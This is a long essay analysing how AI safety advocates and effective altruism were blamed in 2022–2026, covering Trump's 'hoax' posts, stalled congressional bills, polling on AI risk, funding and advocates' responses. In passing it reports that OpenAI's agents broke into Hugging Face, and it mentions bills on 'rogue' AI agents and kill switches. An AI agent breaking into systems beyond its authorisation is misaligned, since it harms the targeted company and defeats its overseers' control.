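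Coxon's resignation widened the gap. Within about 48 hours Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led one of those attempts, called the risk "scary as hell". Four days before Trump's posts, Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Republican and Democratic senators had demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Two days after the posts, House members of both parties urged their leaders to pass AI safeguards before "true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). These Republicans plainly did not accept that the danger was a Democratic hoax. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had moved to restrict data centres over the summer, though not necessarily because he feared AI itself.

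Safety groups had been courting conservatives for some time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Bannon and Glenn Beck had endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities as Bernie Sanders, Ralph Nader, labour unions and a conservative think tank. In July Public First Action began a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

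The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* presents this kind of work as infiltration. It argues that effective altruists' money built a fake grassroots movement on the right through groups such as Humans First, and that conservatives who join it are helping to give progressive institutions control over speech. It calls "safety" the most elastic word in Washington, which is a fair complaint given how companies and officials have used it. Conservatives also deserve to know who pays for a campaign aimed at them. But the theory does not easily explain Hawley, who was working on a licensing plan for AI in 2023, or the 99 senators who voted to keep state AI laws in 2025.

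Divisions inside the administration are harder to see. No senior official seems to have publicly defended effective altruism or contradicted the president about the hoax. Curi and Caputo note that some officials had previously put aside their complaints about Anthropic. They also found that many people in the White House think of Anthropic as a company full of Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians".

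### From "super intelligence" to the tax authorities

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". The post was about vocabulary, as Stanciuc (2026) makes clear in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, though out of context it sounds like a threat against people who oppose AI. The order binds only federal agencies, and Trump did not say what would happen to anyone else who used the old term. Some White House web pages still used it.

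The Justice Department told its staff to adopt the new term, including in court filings "when appropriate". Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos told Fox News that he liked the change because "artificial" was unflattering. The term was an odd choice for a campaign against doomers, since it describes the form of AI that safety researchers fear most, and Trump was assuring people at the time that the robots would not take over. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of AI, popularised "superintelligence" as a word for an intellect that greatly surpasses human abilities in almost every field.

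A president's words can still lead to official action, and safety groups had reason to watch the tax authorities. On 2 September, before Coxon resigned, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote to the Treasury to challenge its reported plan to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organisations, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. Officials reportedly wanted to finish much of the work before the midterms. The committee noted that federal law forbids senior officials from asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate a particular taxpayer. In November, *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (Walker, 2026) linked new criminal investigations to a directive Trump issued after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

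By early December, no public evidence had emerged that any of this had reached an AI safety group, or that the administration had opened an investigation into Coefficient Giving, METR or the Centre for Effective Altruism. An investigation could exist without anyone outside the government knowing. The known official measures against the people Trump's allies attacked that autumn were those against Anthropic. They dated from February, and a federal appeals court partly upheld them the day after Curi and Caputo published the memo.

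## What the blame has cost safety work

By December 2026, critics had been blaming AI safety advocates for four years. In that time the advocates gained money, public attention and supporters in Congress. They might have gained more without the blame, so these gains do not prove it was harmless. The table compares the eight cases, and its last column includes losses that had other causes.

| Case | Harm or fear | Main accusers | Accusation | Three-part test | Loss |
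|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX, 2022 | A fraud that cost customers over $8 billion | Critics of effective altruism | The donor's philosophy discredits AI safety | Excessive and about identity, but most accusers gained little | Grants and trust, mostly because of the fraud itself |
| Extinction warnings, from 2023 | AI hype and neglect of present harms | AI ethics scholars, writers on the left | The warnings are advertising and a distraction | Partly fair to a few chief executives, excessive for everyone else; gain unclear | Probably some allies on the left |
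| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The near-collapse of OpenAI | Investors, chiefly Vinod Khosla | Ideology led the board to dismiss Altman | Khosla's version meets all three conditions | Little that the blame itself caused |
| Fellowships and SB 1047, 2023–24 | Rules that shut out start-ups and open models | Venture capitalists, Yann LeCun, some journalists | Advocates help large companies capture regulators | Mostly ordinary criticism; Andreessen came close | A weaker bill, then a veto |
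| "Woke AI", from 2025 | Biased chatbots, limits on military use | The Trump administration | Safety is a progressive scheme | Trump's attack on Anthropic came close | Staff and status at a federal institute; Anthropic's defence work |
| Sacks and the subpoenas, 2025 | State AI laws, opposition to OpenAI's restructuring | David Sacks, OpenAI | Anthropic sells fear; Musk is behind OpenAI's critics | Partly; the accusers stood to gain, but they alleged specific acts | Time, insurance and perhaps confidential sources |
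| Attack on Altman's home, 2026 | An alleged attempted murder | Chris Lehane and others | "Doomer" talk leads to violence | Lehane came close | Reputation, and strain on organisers |
| Autumn 2026 | Public alarm about AI | Trump and his allies | Effective altruists manufactured the alarm | The clearest case | No known official action against safety groups |

The clearest losses from the blame came in the two cases where accusers could cancel a contract or send a subpoena. In most of the others, the damage was slight, hard to measure or mainly due to something else. Khosla's attack met all three conditions and changed almost nothing. The Pentagon could shut Anthropic out of defence work regardless of what it called the company. SB 1047 is a partial exception because legislators weakened it partly to placate people who had believed false claims, though those claims were about the bill rather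 than its supporters.

### Accusations that contradict each other

Critics have called safety advocates both salespeople for the AI industry and saboteurs who want to shut it down, and both reactionaries and woke progressives. Some of these accusations conflict less than they seem to, because the AI safety community is so varied that two opposite accusations may each be true of some members, though neither is true of everyone.

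Contradictions between the accusations would matter more if the same people had to believe all of them. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen et al., 2023) found that people who believed one of two contradictory conspiracy theories tended to reject the other. Psychologists had previously thought that many people could believe both. In *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012), the more strongly students believed that Princess Diana had faked her death, the more strongly they also believed that she had been murdered. The 2023 paper found that such correlations came mainly from people who rejected both theories.

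The later finding fits AI safety better. A reader of *Jacobin* may conclude that safety advocates are selling AI, while a viewer of Fox News may conclude that they are wrecking it. Each can come to distrust the advocates without hearing the other's accusation.

Attacks on motives can also pass for healthy scepticism. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated the second speaker's reply on a seven-point scale of reasonableness. As the researchers predicted, a personal attack seemed less unreasonable when it looked like a challenge to someone's authority. Safety advocates often appeal to authority, for instance by pointing out that Hinton and Bengio agree with them, so they are especially vulnerable to this kind of attack.

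### Discrediting the people who give the warning

Blame could reduce advocates' influence by leading officials to stop listening to them, making the issue partisan, discouraging donors and recruits, or causing advocates to censor themselves.

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct research on whether personal attacks make people stop listening. In two experiments, one with 439 college students and the other with 199 adults, participants read a series of scientific claims, each followed by a criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist who made the claim, or both. The personal attacks lowered participants' attitudes to the claims about as much as criticism of the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest lowered them about as much as alleging fraud.

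The result about conflicts of interest is bad for AI safety because so many of the accusations are about funding. Finding out that a group gets money from Coefficient Giving takes a few minutes, far less time than finding a mistake in its research. The effect may be weaker on legislators, who can hear from several sides over months, than on the experiment's participants, who read only a few sentences. Discounting a claim because of a conflict of interest is also sometimes sensible, so not all of the effect is bias.

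People can believe a warning even if they distrust those who give it, and many Americans evidently do so with the best-known people warning about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", as several of those leaders had warned.

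### Congress after September

Legislators' behaviour is a more direct test of whether officials stopped listening. In September 2026 they had several AI safety plans to choose from, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
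- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal still wanted their 2025 bill on federal testing, with the Energy Department in charge.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted a "kill switch" in the most powerful models.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal department for AI.

None had enough support to pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but also wanted the industry to take the lead. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill by 29 September.

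There is little sign that the campaign by Trump's allies against effective altruism caused the delay. The senators gave ordinary reasons for it. Cruz said the parties had not yet agreed on a bill, and another Republican leader mentioned the tight timetable. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Trump's opposition to regulation presumably mattered more than any of these reasons, but a president can hold up a bill without such a campaign.

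The campaign also did not silence Republicans who already cared about the subject. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing and promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

After the November elections, two Democrats competed to lead the new Senate majority, and AI safety became part of the contest. On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both of them that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked for a "day-one plan" to support independent evaluators and hold AI companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

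One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, soon published a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The other, Chuck Schumer, had led the Senate's previous effort on AI in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticized him for doing much of that work in private and asked for public hearings this time. More scrutiny is also likely because Democrats will gain subpoena power in January. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, were already tracking planned inquiries, with categories for AI companies and for the industry's ties to the White House.

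So far these are letters and plans. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that any law will have to survive a presidential veto, and welcomed this as a chance for lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators.

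Officials abroad paid even less attention to the American attacks, and Trump's word "hoax" evidently did not deter two leaders from seeking international agreement on AI. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Neither call is binding, and the United States could weaken or ignore an agreement.

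### Party lines

Republican votes will be harder to get if AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, as climate change did. In *The Politicization of Climate Change*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) used Gallup polls to show that Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on global warming between 2001 and 2010, even as the scientific evidence grew stronger.

This is partly because people take cues from politicians. In experiments described in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018), Democrats and Republicans both liked a climate policy better when they thought their own party had proposed it. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) draws on decades of news coverage and argues that many Republicans became sceptical about climate change in reaction to Democratic politicians, who were prominent advocates of action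 in that coverage.

AI safety could therefore become partisan either because Republican voters follow Trump or because they turn against a cause that Democrats have adopted. Hickenlooper's letter recommended a select committee partly because it would position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democratic support like this could hurt AI safety's standing with Republicans more than an insult from the Pentagon would.

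American opinion on AI was not always divided by party. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and psychology, found that political alignment had no significant effect on how worried people were about AI overall. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found the parties level on its broad question about AI, after several years in which Republicans had been more worried. A partisan gap does appear in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

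| Survey | Share who say they are or think | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 46% | 37% |
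| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Associated Press, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

(The first and fourth rows compare liberals with conservatives; the others compare the parties.)

Only the first and fourth rows use the same question, so the table as a whole doesn't show a trend. Between those two, the gap opened because concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Conservatives might also have become more worried if their leaders had not dismissed the danger. But a smaller gap had already appeared by March, so the autumn campaign can't have created it.

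Republican voters are also much less opposed to regulation than their leaders. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) found in May that only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

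Who gives the warning may matter more to conservatives. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Yet participants supported all six policies tested, including a kill switch and stronger controls on chip exports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trump's allies may therefore have been attacking an argument that had never persuaded many conservatives and wasn't needed to win support for the policies.

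### Did the autumn campaign backfire?

Forlini suggested in September that concern about AI had grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The campaign may have backfired, but this evidence does not establish that it did.

The dates don't support this. Sputnik's *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report in Chinese by the Russian state news agency, says that the polling took place online from 13 to 15 September. Trump posted about the "hoax" on the 14th. The poll therefore measured opinion just as the campaign was starting, and too early to show its effect. (The polling company is called Public First but is not the super PAC network of that name.)

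The figure also depends heavily on the question. Of those *Politico* polled, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% saw a substantial or moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The rest didn't know. A "moderate" risk could mean anything from one chance in a hundred to one in three. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, begun in late May, in which only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Quinnipiac asked only whether people were concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten survival, and 73% said they were.

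The 63% figure may not have been a rise. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilisation. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to call the later figure a sudden panic.

Better evidence suggests that opinion had been souring for some time before the campaign. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported a long-term rise in concern, based on a June survey. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cited a March Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%. But in September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

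Even a perfect series of polls showing a jump in September would not reveal its cause, because Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face break-in and the company heads' requests for a slowdown were in the news during the same weeks as Trump's posts. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* observed that until then the backlash had mostly concerned tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. The campaign may have reassured some Republicans while the warnings alarmed everyone else, and the polls would look much the same. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would have to show its messages to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

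The polls do rule out a large shift in Trump's favour. In October, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and about eight in ten told the Associated Press's pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Politico*'s respondents were more divided over falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, which 43% would accept and 37% would not.

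Public support may count for less in Congress than these figures suggest. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two top issues, and officials can safely ignore a worry that doesn't affect votes. By November, more than half of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. But the pollsters asked about AI directly instead of having voters rank it against other issues, and their question included data centres. The public's fears are also broader than those of the AI safety community. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

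### Money and recruits

A scandal can drive supporters away from organisations that resemble the guilty one. *Undeserved Loss* (Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, 2009) examines Swedish mutual funds after a scandal at the insurance company Skandia. Customers also withdrew money from the funds of companies that had done nothing wrong, especially those resembling Skandia.

Safety groups feared much the same after FTX collapsed, but Coefficient Giving, their largest donor, kept increasing its commitments through the "woke AI" campaign and the subpoenas.

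This is weak evidence about other donors. Coefficient Giving was already committed to the cause and had been a target, so it was the donor least likely to be scared off. If a foundation had considered AI safety and quietly chosen another cause, there would be no record of it. Smaller groups are also more exposed. The subpoenas caused the Midas Project's trouble with insurers, and grants to research laboratories don't make up for that.

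There is even less evidence on how the blame has affected recruitment. Colleagues' public support for Coxon suggests that AI safety did not become disreputable inside the AI companies. Conservatives may be avoiding the field because their own leaders call it left-wing, which would make the accusation truer over time. Surveys could test this by asking applicants and, ideally, people who decided not to apply.

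### What advocates stop saying

Research on scientists in other controversial fields gives some idea of how often people censor themselves. In 2003 American politicians publicly questioned the value of a list of federally funded health research projects, many of them about sexual behaviour. The sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed 82. *The Chilling Effect* (2008) reported that about half now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth said the controversy had made them more determined.

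Climate scientists have faced similar attacks for longer. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* covers studies in which they called the attacks "relentless" and coped with graveyard humour. An Australian politician allegedly dismissed climate change as a "semi-religious belief", which is close to what Khosla said of OpenAI's directors. Scientists who speak publicly about medicine face similar tactics. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* lists attacks on a speaker's qualifications, and notes that the attackers usually don't hold claims they like to the same standard. Coxon's critics emphasized his few months at Anthropic, but few asked how long anyone who called the danger a hoax had worked on AI.

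In AI safety, the clearest changes in vocabulary came from the government. In 2025, NIST removed the term "AI safety" from its agreement with outside researchers, which gave those who wanted to keep working with it a reason to drop the term too. Several of Anthropic's leaders have played down their links to effective altruism. Nathan Calvin kept quiet about his subpoena for weeks to protect a bill, but then described the subpoena in detail.

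Others became more outspoken. More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter, and Evan Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of the chance of extinction while still working for Anthropic. These people had famous employers and skills that competitors would pay for. A junior researcher on a one-year grant or an official at a federal agency has more to lose by speaking, and the press is less likely to notice if they keep quiet.

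Self-censorship is also hard to tell from good judgement. If Engagious is right that people support safety rules whether or not they fear a catastrophe, an advocate might sensibly talk to a Republican senator about cyberattacks and leave out extinction. An advocate who was just afraid of being called a doomer would give the same speech. In an anonymous survey like Kempner's, safety researchers could say which words and topics they have dropped, and why.

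## How safety groups have answered the accusations

Besides choosing their words carefully, some advocates have disowned effective altruism, tried to explain it, called for a break with AI companies, looked for allies outside the field, or investigated their accusers.

### Disowning effective altruism

While the memo about Dario Amodei was circulating in the White House in September 2026, Curi and Caputo noted that Anthropic had been working to distance itself from effective altruism. The company has good reasons to do so, since it sells to governments and large businesses, it was preparing to offer shares to the public, and few investors want to be associated with Sam Bankman-Fried. Its leaders are also entitled to say which beliefs they don't hold.

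Many less famous people have also distanced themselves from effective altruism. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, attributes this to scandals, above all FTX. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, written by someone who regrets the change, describes "a tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. It says their motive is strategic, because they want organisations and political alliances far larger than a niche philosophy could support.

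Critics don't believe the denials. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. As Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that its newly rich staff included open effective altruists and others "hiding in plain sight". Torres exaggerates, since a company with Anthropic's sales and investors is not just an arm of a charitable movement. Shultz's accusation is harder to rebut, because a suspicious reader will take any denial as more hiding.

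Anthropic has also kept hiring from the same circles. Holden Karnofsky joined in January 2025. That November, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at the movement's largest funder and was leaving to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith handled the matter better than Anthropic's leaders have, by being open about it. The post discusses whether people who care about safety should work at AI companies at all, and discloses that the communications staff of both organisations saw it before publication.

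Nor did distancing protect Amodei, whom the memo named anyway.

### Explaining the movement in public

The Centre for Effective Altruism has taken the opposite approach. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said in November that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", eNCA reported. He sees the scrutiny as a chance to open up because people are now curious. Opening up would be a change for the movement. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* criticizes much of it for adopting a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed.

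Effective altruists have no leader to speak for them, which makes accusations harder to answer. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks the lack of a leader is a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader also means critics can pick the oddest member they can find and treat that person as typical.

A bigger problem is that Robinson's plan assumes critics have misunderstood, when some understand and still object. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Robinson usually points out that global health gets more money than AI, but that doesn't address who receives the grants. The article also reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research and a convicted fraudster,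 for its administrative staff. Giving an offender an office job can be defended, but the hire caused an uproar that a clearer account of the movement's principles would not have prevented.

AI safety researchers have also tried to correct the record. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. David Sacks had declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Stuart Russell replied that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that even 30 years would be little time to prepare. They were right that the case doesn't depend on short timelines, and Sacks's claim looks worse now, since within a year OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. But another interviewee, Daniel Kokotajlo, was the lead author of a forecast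 called "AI 2027", and advocates who use a date to attract attention should expect people to remember it.

### Breaking with the AI companies

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the magazine *AI Frontiers* published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). The article argued that effective altruists are too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

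The first complaint is easy to support. AI safety groups will probably get some of the fortune that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away, and a group that depends on this money can be compromised even if it is honest. If it persuaded a government to halt Anthropic's work, its donors' fortunes would shrink. Its director would know this and be under pressure when deciding what to study, even if no donor ever mentioned it.

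Some safety researchers have been uneasy for years about the field's relationship with AI companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey from around 2024 that asked 17 prominent experts about the field's mistakes. Daniel Filan of METR answered that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

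The best reply to Williams is that people with ties to the industry keep criticising it. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were well informed because they had worked inside the companies. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates were among its harshest critics. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. He also covered Amodei's response to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Encode had given organisational support to the employees' letter in July, so working with AI companies' staff had not silenced the group.

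A complete break would also leave evaluators unable to test Anthropic's unreleased models, and humanists would have to find another source of money on the same scale.

Those critics spoke before most of the Anthropic money had arrived, though, so their independence is weak evidence about groups that will depend on it. Donors could reduce the problem, but not remove it, by selling their shares before giving and by committing money for many years at once so that they can't punish a critical report. Both steps are more realistic than a boycott.

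Separation may not satisfy hostile critics either, because they can still object to a group's origins, which it can't change by turning down grants. In September Amodei proposed that leading AI companies let METR's evaluators work inside them with "employee-like access". Barrabi (2026) responded in the *New York Post* article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* that METR purports to be "fully independent" but traces its roots to leading effective altruists.

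### When safety advocates blame effective altruism

Dan Hendrycks has made a harsher version of Williams's second complaint, about handing the future to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. In September, Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce. If digital minds could be happy and were easy to copy, a universe full of them might contain far more happiness than one with only people in it, so a strict utilitarian might accept a large risk to humanity. The view that AI could rightly replace us is known as successionism.

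By late November Amodei was answering a related accusation himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to say he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and said society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, who both compete with Anthropic, had been warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control. But Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject, and Anthropic had said that Claude already wrote over 90% of its code in September, so people have some reason to ask how much control the company means to keep.

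Safety advocates who blame effective altruism should face the same three-part test as everyone else.

The first condition is that the blame exceeds the movement's part in the harm. Effective altruists helped to fund OpenAI and staff Anthropic, so they deserve some of the blame for a race they now warn about. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested far more, and many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have had nothing to do with either company. Blaming the whole movement is therefore excessive, though blaming the people who made particular grants or took particular jobs might not be.

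Both writers could gain from shifting the blame. One wants humanists to lead the campaign, and so has an interest in discrediting its current leaders. The other, Hendrycks, has a reason to show that his centre is not part of Bankman-Fried's movement, because it took money from FTX. However, his essay appeared five days before Trump's "hoax" posts, so he was not following the president.

Williams's and Hendrycks's complaints differ most on the third condition, whether the blame falls on identity or on acts. Williams's complaint about closeness to companies is about acts, such as taking jobs and holding shares. Hendrycks's is about what a class of people might do because of their philosophy. That complaint is fair if someone at an AI company has made a decision for the sake of blissful machines, but unfair if people are blamed only for holding the philosophy. Williams is therefore mostly making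 an ordinary criticism, while Hendrycks comes closer to scapegoating.

Anthropic's leaders have left effective altruists to answer the accusations alone but haven't blamed them for anything, so the leaders don't meet the test. Neither distancing nor blaming answers the accusations. A reader who thinks Anthropic is exaggerating the danger to win favourable laws won't change their mind on learning that Amodei isn't part of the effective altruism movement. Blaming effective altruists may also backfire. Trump's allies treat effective altruism and AI safety as one thing, so if a well-known safety researcher attacks effective altruism, they can quote the attack against AI safety.

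### Looking for allies

Humans First, a political advocacy group, works with people whose main worries about AI are jobs, children, surveillance or data centres. Alex McCoy, who runs its work with the left, told Transformer that the safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Safety advocates are few in number without such allies. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

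McCoy attributes both job losses and surveillance to the same problem, which is that a few billionaires can build what they like without anybody's consent. On this view, a parent angry about chatbots and a researcher afraid of extinction want much the same thing.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, which would drop catastrophic risk before its other issues. Calling for a moratorium on data centres can draw a crowd, but a moratorium isn't necessarily good policy and may not affect what companies train in the data centres they already have. Leicht also thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both.

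The best evidence for McCoy is that the Senate voted in July 2025 to keep state AI laws, for reasons that had little to do with fear of catastrophe. Two months later, California passed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk. Leicht could reply that the coalition behind the Senate vote only had to block a measure. Writing a law is harder because the partners have to agree on what goes in it, and the voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 were not voting to require testing of AI models.

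I expect alliances to work best where each partner has its own reasons for wanting the same clause, such as one requiring independent testing or protecting whistleblowers.

To reach new audiences, safety groups also have to trust new speakers. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast on which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down. Critics have already accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruists' money, so it needs to be unusually open about who pays for it.

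### Investigating the accusers

Tyler Johnston's study of posts attacking AI safety is the main example of advocates investigating their accusers. Readers should know if a commentator who mocks "doomers" works for a group that AI investors fund. One such group, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed $140 million.

The same method works just as well in the other direction. Marc Andreessen, one of that network's largest donors, has dismissed communication about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) traced Coxon's connections and concluded that a long-time doomer had joined the AI companies and then timed his departure with help from an experienced network. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, so he has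 interests of his own. He conceded that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. By the account he was disputing, Coxon also left two months before his shares vested, so any publicity he gained cost him money.

Johnston and Goertzel both found real connections but inferred more planning than those connections can prove. Safety advocates may also come off badly when the two sides' funding is compared, because Coefficient Giving's planned commitments for 2026 alone are many times what Leading the Future has raised. Most of Coefficient Giving's money pays for research rather than advertising, but a hostile newspaper could play down that difference.

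Advocates should still publish what they find about their opponents, preferably alongside a full account of their own funding. But an accuser's motives don't determine whether the accusation is true. METR, for example, has ties to effective altruism even if a lobbyist was the first to mention them.

### Evidence about what works

Advocates have little evidence for choosing between these responses. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors, points out that some of the feared harms lie in the future, which limits useful feedback on strategy. That is a weaker excuse for the lack of evidence on persuasion, which researchers can test now.

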